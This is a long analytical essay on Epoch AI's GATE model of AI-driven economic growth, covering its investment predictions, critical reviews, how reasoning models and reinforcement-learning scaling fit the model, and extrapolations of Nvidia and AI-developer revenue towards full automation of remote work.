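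The planner does buy more, and foresight makes it willing to pay almost any price. Epoch AI puts the world's labour income at around $50 trillion a year. Someone certain that AI will eventually do all this work would lose something like $25 trillion for every six months of delay, before any discounting, and could justify spending that much to avoid it. GATE's adjustment costs make it very expensive to buy chips quickly. Spending the whole $25 trillion on chips in 2025 would add a little over five times the starting stock. That hardware would cost about $55 billion at the ordinary price, so the planner would be paying roughly 460 times as much to have it sooner.

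No real chipmaker could accept such an offer, because new factories take too long to build. The $25 trillion therefore results partly from the formula for adjustment costs, which makes rapid investment expensive but never rules it out.

The planner also captures every benefit of research, because its objective is the average household's welfare and it has no rivals. A company that discovers a better algorithm gets only part of the value, since rivals copy it within months and customers keep much of the gain. The planner therefore funds research that no company would pay for.

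Finally, the planner can automate even bricklaying without robots. Epoch AI directly links this assumption to the unrealistic 20% of output that goes to AI immediately. If each AI bricklayer also needed a robot, automation would pay off more slowly and the first chips would be worth less.

### What the add-ons change

Epoch AI built three optional add-ons to moderate GATE's predictions. The research add-on, called the R&D wedge, makes research look less productive to the planner than it is. With a wedge of 10, the planner treats a research budget of $10 billion as $1 billion when deciding how much to spend. The wedge slows progress less than this suggests, because GATE assumes strongly diminishing returns to research spending. Cutting the budget to a tenth slows progress by only 28%.

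It's hard to tell exactly how the wedge works. In its paper, Epoch AI describes a planner that plans under a mistaken belief, after which the simulation applies the true returns. In its documentation, Epoch AI adds that the wedge also lowers the real benefit to society, which would make it a harsher test. The formula in both seems to be missing a division by the wedge. Taken literally, it would make an extra dollar of research look about seven times *more* rewarding when the wedge is 10.

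The uncertainty add-on takes away the planner's perfect foresight. The planner considers several possible relationships between compute and automation, which are identical at first but level off at different points. It can rule one out only when automation passes the point where that relationship levels off. A planner that fears wasting its money invests less until then. However, Epoch AI always sets the true relationship to be the one that leads to full automation, so any doubt the planner has about full automation turns out to be mistaken.

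The labour add-on fixes every worker to one task for life, which gives the "stay put" columns in the table above. Epoch AI says neither this nor perfectly free movement is realistic. Real workers retrain slowly and at some cost, so the real outcome presumably falls between the two, though the model can't show where.

In June 2025, Epoch AI compared the default run, GATE A, with a version that had all three add-ons, GATE B. In GATE B, the wedge was 10 and the planner saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Growth is more than 20% a year in GATE A when AI can do 30% of tasks, but only 12% in GATE B when AI can do 40%. Growth in GATE B still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho had expected the add-ons to make a bigger difference, and this was one reason they came to think explosive growth was plausible in more scenarios than before.

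The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than that, because both versions assume eventual full automation. GATE B is a real problem for the view that AI will do every task but Baumol effects will keep growth ordinary. People who doubt that AI will get that far can accept both simulations without becoming any less sceptical.

### Predicted and actual spending

Investment is the easiest prediction to check, since it applies to 2025. Epoch AI based its starting figure for chips, $200 billion a year, on the roughly $50 billion a quarter that major AI firms spent in 2024. GATE's optimal level for 2025 is 125 times as much, or about $25 trillion. According to Epoch AI, including both the research wedge and the uncertainty add-on lowers investment from 24% to around 15% of world output. That is still about $16 trillion. The $500 billion of commitments associated with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre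 project, would cover 2% of the default figure for 2025 alone.

Spending has grown quickly since then without closing the gap. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate by Josh You (2026) that puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. It would take 625 companies spending at that rate to reach $25 trillion. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but at fourfold growth Anthropic alone would still need more than four and a half years to reach what GATE recommended for 2025. (A developer's compute bill isn't quite the same as capital spending, because it can include rent for chips that other companies own.)

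Potlogea and Ho admit they can't fully explain the difference. The research wedge hardly changes investment in 2025, perhaps because it applies to research and leaves the planner with all the gains from buying chips. They also suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, may not know what robots will cost, or may assume that the future will resemble the past. They acknowledge that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They conclude that the results should move people at least somewhat towards thinking that the world invests too little in AI, setting aside the harm AI might do.

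That inference seems weak. GATE recommends investing more than a hundred times what anyone spends, which is at least as much reason to doubt the model as to doubt the investors, particularly since the model allows chips to be bought faster than factories can make them. The rapid growth in spending since 2025 does suggest that developers expect large returns, but it doesn't help much in choosing between GATE and a more modest model, since both could predict that spending would rise.

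### The reviews and the economists' objections

The economist Ben Golub wrote a long review of the paper, which Epoch AI published. He thought the paper could appear in a leading economics journal and especially liked its distinction between better software, which improves every chip, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. He worried most about the fixed ρ. An AI system that does routine work may make an experienced employee more valuable at first and then, a few years later, supervise or replace that employee. Golub thought many of GATE's qualitative results might be fragile if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy. In the paper, Epoch AI concedes that these relationships are likely to be more complex and to change.

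This objection is more serious than most because Epoch AI recommends GATE for its qualitative results, and those depend on ρ too. Users could ignore the exact growth rates, but not the general picture. Epoch AI tried different fixed values of ρ, which doesn't test what happens when ρ changes over time.

Golub also disliked the idea of accumulating labour. A digital worker is a copy of a program that someone can switch on or off, and only the chips and algorithms behind it accumulate. Epoch AI calls accumulating labour a metaphor and expects other formulations to give similar predictions. The disagreement is mostly about wording, although Golub's version makes it clearer that each digital worker needs physical equipment.

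He was fairly forgiving about the planner. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach the same result as a benevolent planner, so research spillovers would be the main difference. But he wanted taxes and subsidies in the model, and he questioned whether companies do too little AI research. They ignore the risks they impose on everyone else, and a race for monopoly profits could make them spend too much. GATE's research wedge can only lower investment below the planner's level, so it doesn't cover overspending.

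Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours on his review of GATE and skimmed parts of the paper. He thought GATE modelled how money from automation pays for more chip factories better than earlier models of rapid AI progress, including Tom Davidson's and simpler ones by Daniel Kokotajlo. This is probably GATE's clearest advance over Davidson's work. Of the processes in GATE, this reinvestment also takes the longest in reality, since automation has to generate the money before anyone can spend it on a factory.

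Benzell and Fradkin were much less convinced. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their minds. Benzell pointed out that global growth includes the output of people who mine ore by hand. He supposed that a quarter of all work could be automated without new physical equipment, and estimated that AI would have to take over all of it by 2027 to produce such growth. He gave some chance to an intelligence explosion within a few years, but mainly didn't believe that it could affect output so soon.

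Fradkin added that companies adopting a new technology often spend years reorganising before they produce more. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. GATE does not include this delay, since a digital worker in the model is as productive as a human from its first day.

They also objected to using one ρ for every pair of tasks, which assumes that trimming hedges and driving buses are as hard to substitute for each other as any other pair. Benzell thought most pairs were probably fairly good substitutes and that a minority of close complements would hold the economy back. If he's right, an average ρ will understate the bottlenecks, and users should choose a more negative value.

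Benzell also complained that GATE treats training as a single shared effort, when about five leading laboratories do much the same work separately. He wanted to divide the training compute by five, which would lower it by 0.7 orders of magnitude and reduce automation by about ten percentage points once it is under way. He guessed that this might delay automation by only a year.

He cared most about saving. Workers now receive about two-thirds of income, but if AI did everything, all of it would go to the owners of capital. Investment could then rise or fall depending on how much those owners save, and a model with one average household can't show which would happen. People who expect to be rich soon might also save less today. Benzell had already suggested to Tamay Besiroglu, one of GATE's developers, that users should be able to set the saving rate. The 24% of output would then have been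 an input that anybody could dispute, rather than an apparent result of the model.

Potlogea and Ho's general reply, in the June article from Epoch AI, is that GATE is criticized from both directions. Economists object that it leaves out robots, slow adoption and imperfect competition, while some AI researchers think AI could improve its own software much faster than GATE allows. Potlogea and Ho also warn that adding more and more bottlenecks would risk forcing the model to give an answer chosen in advance. They recommend moderate confidence, and they think it would be a mistake to put the chance of growth above 30% a year by the end of the century below 1% or above 99%.

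Few people could object to so wide a range, but the argument from opposite criticisms is little help with dates, because the errors affect different periods and needn't cancel. Accounting for robots, retraining and reorganisation would mostly delay the surge, while accounting for new inventions would mostly add to growth after it had begun. In a corrected GATE, the surge could easily start later than in the current version, with faster growth afterwards.

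### After full automation

Some readers think that GATE is too cautious about what follows full automation, and its equations support this view. In the model, training compute only extends the range of tasks that AI can do and reduces the compute needed to perform the harder ones. Once a training run is large enough for full automation, further training does neither, so the planner has no reason to train anything again. In reality, developers would presumably go on to build systems for work that no human can do, but GATE's list of tasks contains only what people do today.

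The growth rate also levels off, for a related reason. When AI can do every task, the planner can buy labour like machinery, and doubling both labour and machinery doubles output. That allows fast growth for as long as the planet can support more chips. But with general productivity constant and research on chips and software close to its limits, little is left to push the growth rate higher. Epoch AI notes that a plateau is common in models based on accumulating labour and capital, and lists research outside AI among the additions that could show whether the plateau is real.

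## How do the models handle reasoning models?

Until 2024, AI companies improved their language models mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. In late 2024 they shifted their emphasis to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. OpenAI's o1 made the resulting "reasoning models" famous, and o3 followed four months later.

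The move to reasoning models affected inference more than training at first. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost roughly 1% more to train than their base models. But reinforcement learning let them make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, and he attributes most of the improvement to the extra length.

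GATE came out after o1, and Epoch AI's announcement mentions reasoning models as a case where more inference compute lets AI automate more tasks. GATE has a formula for that effect but no comparable one for reinforcement learning.

### Trading inference for training

In GATE, the capability of an AI system is

C × ι^(1/m)

where C is the training compute of the largest run and ι (the Greek letter iota) is the inference multiplier, which measures how far the system increases its inference compute above the minimum. The exponent contains m, the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. With the default of 2, it takes two orders of magnitude of inference to replace one of training. For example, a run of 10^30 FLOP with 100 times the inference is as capable as a run of 10^31 FLOP without it.

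The default maximum for ι is 10^5, so inference can multiply the effective training compute by at most 10^2.5, or about 316. Automating every task still requires a capability of 10^36.5 FLOP, the training requirement T, but with maximum inference a training run of about 10^34 FLOP can reach it.

Epoch AI takes both settings from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 work, which predates the well-known reasoning models. They estimated that developers could increase inference by two to six orders of magnitude in exchange for less training, depending on the task, and GATE uses the midpoint, four. The fifth order comes from undoing "overtraining", the practice of training a small model for longer than usual so that it will be cheaper to run. They found evidence that m is between 1 and 2, so the default is at the cautious end of that range. Users can set m from 1 to 4 and the maximum multiplier from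 10^3 to 10^7.

In GATE, the extra capability requires more inference compute, calculated separately for each task. If a task needs more training than the largest run provides, the inference compute it requires is multiplied by the ratio of the training needed to the training provided, raised to the power m. A task that needs ten times more training than the model had requires 100 times more inference. A task at the limit requires 100,000 times more, and beyond the limit no amount of inference is enough.

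The task halfway along GATE's scale from easiest to hardest normally requires a training run of 10^33.2 FLOP. After a run of that size, the world's starting supply of inference compute could run 320 million digital workers on the task. If the largest run were only 10^32.2 FLOP, the same chips could run 3.2 million, because each worker would need 100 times as much inference compute.

The penalty is much more serious for the hardest tasks. Suppose the largest run has just reached 10^34 FLOP, so that AI can technically do every task. About 62% of tasks then need only the ordinary amount of inference compute, and the other 38% carry a penalty. One digital worker on the hardest task would need 10^29 effective FLOP a year, ten times the world's starting supply. The hardware would cost about $100 billion at the efficiency of early 2025, or $10 million if software had reached its default ceiling.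 Full automation here means that AI can do every task, but the planner would presumably keep employing people for the hardest work until the largest run grew.

### A gain that comes only once

Since simple tasks use little compute whatever the maximum is, GATE sets ι to its maximum from the beginning and lets the planner decide which tasks are worth the extra compute. Capability is therefore always 316 times the largest training run. This constant multiplier brings every milestone closer but doesn't make capability grow any faster, so if training compute doubles in eight months, capability does too, with or without reasoning.

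The 2.5 orders of magnitude that GATE allows, a factor of 316, are equivalent to five years of growth at Epoch AI's trend of five orders of magnitude per decade. GATE applies all of it on the first day of the simulation, which raises the starting capability from 10^25.7 to 10^28.2 FLOP. Real systems had used much less of it by then. When m is 2, making chains of thought 30 times as long is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 5.5.

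GATE already includes part of the progress in reasoning models since March 2025, so the fact that it came out before most of that progress doesn't by itself show that it is too slow. It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning does something that a fixed multiplier can't represent.

### Where a new training method would go

In a footnote, Epoch AI describes GATE's single training run as one continuous process whose phases include pretraining, synthetic data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A FLOP counts the same in every phase, so the arrival of reasoning training barely shows up in the model. The reinforcement learning behind R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took an estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would add 1.2% to GATE's starting run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

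Raising S to count the new method as better software would be a poor alternative, for three reasons. S grows smoothly with research spending, so it can't jump when somebody discovers a new method. A higher S also makes every digital worker cheaper to run, whereas reasoning models became more expensive per answer. And if most of o1's improvement came from longer chains of thought, as Ord believes, the inference multiplier has already counted it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* does treat o1 as a software improvement, attributing its gains to a major algorithmic innovation and not to much more training compute.

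Users could instead lower T, but this would bring forward the automation of all tasks, including physical ones, even though the results that motivate the change come mostly from mathematics and code. They could also raise the size of the starting run, which GATE caps at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is four times the default, or a little over a year of growth at the trend. None of these adjustments is obviously right. The best is probably a modest increase in S that covers only the improvement at a fixed length of reasoning.

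### How far reasoning training could grow

Epoch's newsletter followed reinforcement learning much more closely than GATE does. (Its articles give their authors' views, not necessarily the institute's, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.) Early on, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* noted that R1's reinforcement learning had cost only about $1 million and expected much better results once companies spent a few orders of magnitude more. The article adds that this was partly why Erdil, despite his long timelines, predicted faster AI progress in 2025.

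The fullest analysis is in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, also from 2025. OpenAI had published a chart showing that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly counting only the reasoning stage. The absolute amounts were secret, so the article looked at models with published details:

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Share of the base model's pretraining |
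|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 | About 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 | Less than 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Less than 10^20 | Less than 0.01% |

The last two models had first been trained on examples of reasoning written by other models, so they may be weak evidence of how much compute it takes to advance the frontier. Even the R1 figure is uncertain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the share at 3.75% for R1-Zero, a version of R1, but it measures GPU-hours, whereas Epoch AI estimated FLOP.

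The largest training runs then used more than 10^26 FLOP, roughly 170 times the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning. If companies kept multiplying their reasoning compute by ten every three to five months, they would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought progress might slow at that point, and listed other possible obstacles: a shortage of suitable problems, weak transfer to subjects without checkable answers, and the cost of experiments to find out what works. But better data and algorithms might keep progress fast after compute growth had slowed.

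The prediction about compute held up well for at least one company. In July 2025, a chart in xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the same point.

Scaling reinforcement learning further takes far more compute once it uses as much as pretraining. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten increases total training compute by 9%. Once the two are equal, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. Companies therefore got the early improvements with little extra compute, and GATE, which counts only the total, would have shown hardly any growth in training during the period when reasoning models improved fastest.

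### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord's estimate of the returns starts from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, as compute grows by a factor of 100. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more of it.

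He checked this against OpenAI's training curve for o3, where four orders of magnitude more training raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Comparisons between models gave a similar result, with o1 needing about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning.

To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses estimates that 1,000 times more inference improves a model as much as 100 times more training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more pretraining, so an equal improvement from reinforcement learning would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He calculates that for Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

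If these ratios are right, increasing reinforcement learning by one order of magnitude is worth only as much as increasing pretraining by a third of an order of magnitude, and GATE is badly wrong to add the two together for any run in which reinforcement learning dominates. But the ratios come from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, and they describe OpenAI's methods at one moment.

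Khatri and colleagues ran a much more controlled test, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems with various reinforcement-learning methods and measured the share of 1,000 held-out problems that each model solved. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. In one of their comparisons, B was about 2 for their best method, ScaleRL. With that value, three times C_mid achieves 90% of the possible gain and ten times C_mid achieves 99%, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

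Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Ceilings differed between methods, and their best method had a ceiling of 0.61. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which no increase in compute could have done. Some methods that looked better in small runs fell behind in large ones, and effective compute can't represent this dependence on scale.

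The ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A larger model beat the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, although it slowed the early stages. This suggests that reinforcement learning works best alongside larger base models and longer inference, so companies can't rely on it alone to reach full automation. GATE's single total is more defensible if all the parts grow together. But the experiments tested models on problems like those in training, and neither model was close to the frontier.

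How far the gains spread to other work matters more for automation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, generating about 1.6 million solutions for each model. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not make it better in general.

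This result fits poorly with GATE, which assumes that more training moves AI steadily through a single sequence of tasks without losing the ability to do earlier ones. The models in the experiment were small by current standards and trained for only 200 steps, so frontier companies with far more varied problems may see better transfer. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement-learning compute alone predicts how much of the economy AI can automate.

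Cheng and colleagues also found that, after reinforcement learning, the models usually solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. Training had concentrated them on fewer strategies, and Qwen's average fell from 3.24 per question to 2.66. Repeated attempts are one way to use more inference, so in these cases training left less for extra inference to add, which complicates the inference multiplier. There were exceptions, such as a planning task where Qwen rarely succeeded. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate there from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

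GATE's formula gives inference the same proportional value after any kind of training. But the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes long chains of thought more valuable and often makes repeated sampling less valuable, so m and the maximum multiplier probably change with training methods.

### Do high inference costs last?

Ord worries more about the cost of inference, which recurs with every use. Frontier developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, so using 30 times as much inference was a serious expense. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the academic version of Ord's essay, concludes that most future gains from this approach will require reasoning chains, and therefore deployment costs, to keep growing by orders of magnitude. Erdil's essay makes the related claim that AI agents become slower and more expensive as they take on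 harder work.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepted much of this. It agreed that, when a model can solve a task at all, more inference is often a cheaper way to improve results than more reinforcement learning. It also agreed that newly possible tasks tend to need long outputs. But it argued that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year.

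Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of having AI do a given job falls five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $500 two years later. The savings come from smaller models that imitate larger ones, more concise reasoning, and better chips and software. The article also questions Ord's estimate of 10,000, since OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost. It notes that each tenfold increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with ScaleRL as with an older method, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

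The article acknowledges weaknesses in its own trend. Models may need some minimum size to act as competent general agents, however well they imitate larger ones, and small imitators tend to be brittle. These imitators also do unusually well on benchmarks, so the real cost of doing someone's job may be falling more slowly than the trend suggests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support from a large collection of benchmark prices. It finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen remarkably fast, and that much of the progress at the top has depended on more expensive models.

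Those two findings are compatible, as an example from GATE illustrates. Suppose the largest training run grows at Epoch AI's trend of 3.2 times a year. With m at 2, the inference penalty on any particular task falls by the square of that growth, or about tenfold a year. A task that starts at the limit, where it needs 100,000 times the ordinary inference compute, therefore takes about five years to reach the ordinary amount. Meanwhile, harder tasks keep entering at the limit, so the penalty persists at the frontier until the largest run reaches T, even though it disappears for each earlier task. The match with Epoch AI's tenfold figure is partly a coincidence, because only larger training runs reduce the penalty in GATE, while in practice much of the reduction comes from smaller models and shorter reasoning.

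The delay between first success and an affordable price is therefore more useful for economic forecasts than either cost alone. A hundredfold cost penalty would last two years if costs fell tenfold a year, and almost three if they fell fivefold. It could last longer if chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that shortages will raise the price of the best systems if current trends continue, while efficiency gains soon bring today's capabilities to cheaper models.

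Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that AI systems use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks, which may also explain some of the apparent rise in inference costs. If a system writes 100 times as many tokens to do a job that would take a person 100 times as long, the cost per hour of human work hasn't changed. In GATE, that would mean running a digital worker for longer without changing ι. Token counts alone therefore can't show how much of the multiplier developers have used up. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably didn't depend on unsustainable inference.

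Falling inference prices alone are not a reason to lower m, because the exchange rate compares training and inference at one time, and GATE already represents falling prices through better chips, better software and larger runs. Ord's figures do bear on m directly. He uses an estimate that 1,000 times more inference is worth 100 times more training, which gives an m of 1.5 and is more favourable to inference than GATE's default. The case for a higher maximum multiplier is weaker, though Epoch AI's article says that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that no amount of inference could have achieved before.

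### What happens if m is 1?

The most favourable value of m that GATE allows is 1, which means that inference replaces training one for one. The maximum multiplier of 10^5 is then equivalent to five orders of magnitude of training instead of 2.5. In the table, T and the maximum multiplier stay at their defaults, and training compute grows by five orders of magnitude per decade.

| m | Training run that makes all tasks possible (FLOP) | Years from the starting run, at trend | Inference penalty if a task needs 10 times the run | Penalty if it needs 100 times the run |
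|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (default) | 10^34.0 | 17 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 (Ord's figures) | 10^33.2 | 15 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10^31.5 | 12 | 10 | 100 |

(GATE's own dates are earlier because its planner spends far more than the trend.)

Lowering m from 2 to 1 saves five years and makes automation start earlier. With m at 1, the training run from the start of 2025 is already past the threshold, and AI could do about 12% of tasks immediately instead of the initial 10%. The earlier start matters less than it seems in the default run, because the planner can reach the threshold within about a year anyway.

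A five-year difference matters to anyone choosing between 2035 and 2040, but it overstates the effect on employment, because the hardest task would still cost 100,000 times the ordinary amount when it first became possible. If employers will pay at most 100 times the ordinary amount, automating everything requires a training run of 10^35.5 FLOP with m at 2 and 10^34.5 with m at 1, a difference of one order of magnitude, or two years. By comparison, the range GATE allows for T covers eight orders of magnitude, or 16 years at the same trend.

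## Why does extrapolating AI revenue suggest decades?

GATE predicts automation from computation, but Erdil relies mainly on revenue because he wanted a trend with a recognisable endpoint. He points out that no benchmark tests whether AI can do every remote job, and that nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can. The share of US income that goes to workers does have a recognisable endpoint, but extrapolating it would give a timeline of a century or more.

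He extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, until it matched what the world pays people for remote work. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter, and its customers include the AI companies, the large technology firms and most other buyers of data-centre chips.

### The $20 trillion threshold

Workers receive about 60% of US economic output, and remotable jobs account for 46% of US wages, according to the economists Dingel and Neiman. Workers in these jobs therefore earn 0.60 × 0.46, or about 28%, of US output, which is $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer remotable jobs, a judgement for which he gives no calculation.

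He also keeps the threshold fixed while the economy grows. If the wage bill for remote work rose by 3% a year, it would reach $36 trillion after 20 years, and AI revenue would have to almost double again to match it.

Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter ending October 2024, according to NVIDIA (2025), which is a yearly rate of $140 billion. Reaching $20 trillion would take a 143-fold increase, or slightly more than seven doublings.

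### Three ways to continue the line

Erdil calculates that if Nvidia's revenue keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach the threshold in seven or eight years. But growth since early 2023 had been closer to a straight line, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, the remaining $19.9 trillion would take about 250 years. He considers this estimate much too pessimistic, since he expects widespread automation to speed up the economy eventually.

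Erdil's preferred curve is between the two. In linear growth, the growth rate halves every time revenue doubles. He assumes instead that it falls by about 30% with each doubling.

He supports the slowdown with the history of the internet. By his figures, the revenue of internet companies rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. Then growth became about ten times slower. Revenue is still below $10 trillion a year, and Erdil counts at most two further doublings since 2000 after inflation. (US prices have nearly doubled since then, so $10 trillion would allow almost three. His count requires present revenue of around $6 trillion.)

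### Does the 30% matter?

Erdil says that the exact figure affects the date but not the conclusion that full automation is decades away, because any slowdown at all would lead there. This is easy to check. Suppose the first doubling takes 1.07 years and the growth rate falls by a fraction s after each one. The total for seven doublings is

1.07 × (1 + 1/(1 − s) + 1/(1 − s)² + … + 1/(1 − s)⁶) years

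The 1.07 is 7.5 years, the middle of Erdil's range for constant growth, divided by seven. The calculation starts in October 2024 and assumes exactly seven doublings, a fixed threshold and steady growth within each doubling.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Length of the seventh doubling (years) | Total (years) | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 7.5 | 2032 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 10.5 | 2035 |
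| 20% | 4.1 | 16.1 | 2040 |
| 30% | 9.1 | 27.8 | 2052 |

Erdil's claim is wrong as stated. A 10% slowdown adds only three years, and reaching even 20 years requires a slowdown of about 24% per doubling. The 30% figure therefore matters a great deal, but Erdil chose it as a plausible value between constant and linear growth, without deriving it.

A strong slowdown also makes the $20 trillion threshold, which is a guess, matter more. With constant growth, halving the threshold brings the date forward by about a year. With a 30% slowdown, reaching the threshold takes 28 years, but halving it reduces that to 19 years and doubling it increases that to 41.

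28 years is also well above Erdil's own median of about 20. That median may come mainly from his separate calculation based on computing power, which points to 20 years. Or he may not expect growth to keep slowing all the way to the threshold. The seventh and last doubling takes AI revenue from $10 trillion to $20 trillion, so by this measure AI already does half of all remote work when that doubling begins. Erdil expects growth to accelerate once AI has automated much of the economy. If it accelerated soon enough for the last doubling to take one year instead of nine, the total would be 20 years, though the essay doesn't make this connection.

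### Nvidia's results since the essay

The next table compares Nvidia's quarterly revenue with the three curves, which start from its October 2024 figure of $35.1 billion. The actual figures come from Nvidia's releases and, for October 2026, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The last row uses the company's outlook, as reported in Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

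| Quarter ending | Actual ($ billion) | Linear | Growth falls 30% per doubling | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 55 | 67 | 67 |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 65 | 85 | 93 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 70 | 96 | 109 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 75 | 107 | 128 |
| January 2027 | 130 (outlook, plus or minus 3%) | 80 | 120 | 151 |

The linear extrapolation of Nvidia's revenue was almost exactly right for a year, then far too low. In the latest quarter, its annualized revenue rose by $78 billion, nearly four times the $20 billion that Erdil had observed.

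Erdil's preferred curve was 8% too low for October 2026 and constant growth was 10% too high, so the level of revenue doesn't yet clearly favor either curve. But the direction of growth counts against Erdil's curve, on which growth falls from 91% a year to 57% after the first doubling. Nvidia's actual growth rose from 62% in the first year to 103% in the second.

The curves change considerably if they restart from October 2026. Nvidia's annualized revenue is now $463 billion, about 5.4 doublings below the threshold, and its latest doubling took slightly less than a year. With constant growth, revenue still reaches the threshold in 2032. A slowdown of 10% per doubling now gives 2033, and 20% gives 2036. Erdil's 30% gives 2040, twelve years earlier than the same assumption gave from the 2024 figures. Starting from the slower average pace of the last two years moves this to 2043. His rate of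 slowdown therefore no longer leads to "multi-decade" timelines, at least if the slowdown begins now rather than two years ago.

Strong AI revenue growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against the internet comparison, because one would expect it whether or not a collapse in growth is coming. Internet revenue doubled every year for a decade before its growth collapsed, so a forecaster in 1998 would also have seen two years of excellent growth.

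### OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers' revenue is closer to what Erdil wants to measure, because customers pay them for work that AI does, but it is harder to compare. Developers often quote a "run rate", which is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's version combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

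| Company | Period or date | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | $0.39 billion | Full-year accounts in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | Full-year accounts in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic | Quarter to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic | Quarter to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026 | $81 billion a year | Run rate, unaudited |
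| OpenAI | Quarter to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source, unaudited |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion a year | Run rate from unnamed sources, unaudited |

(Nvidia's quarterly figures are unaudited too, as is normal in the US, but the company has to file them with the regulator.)

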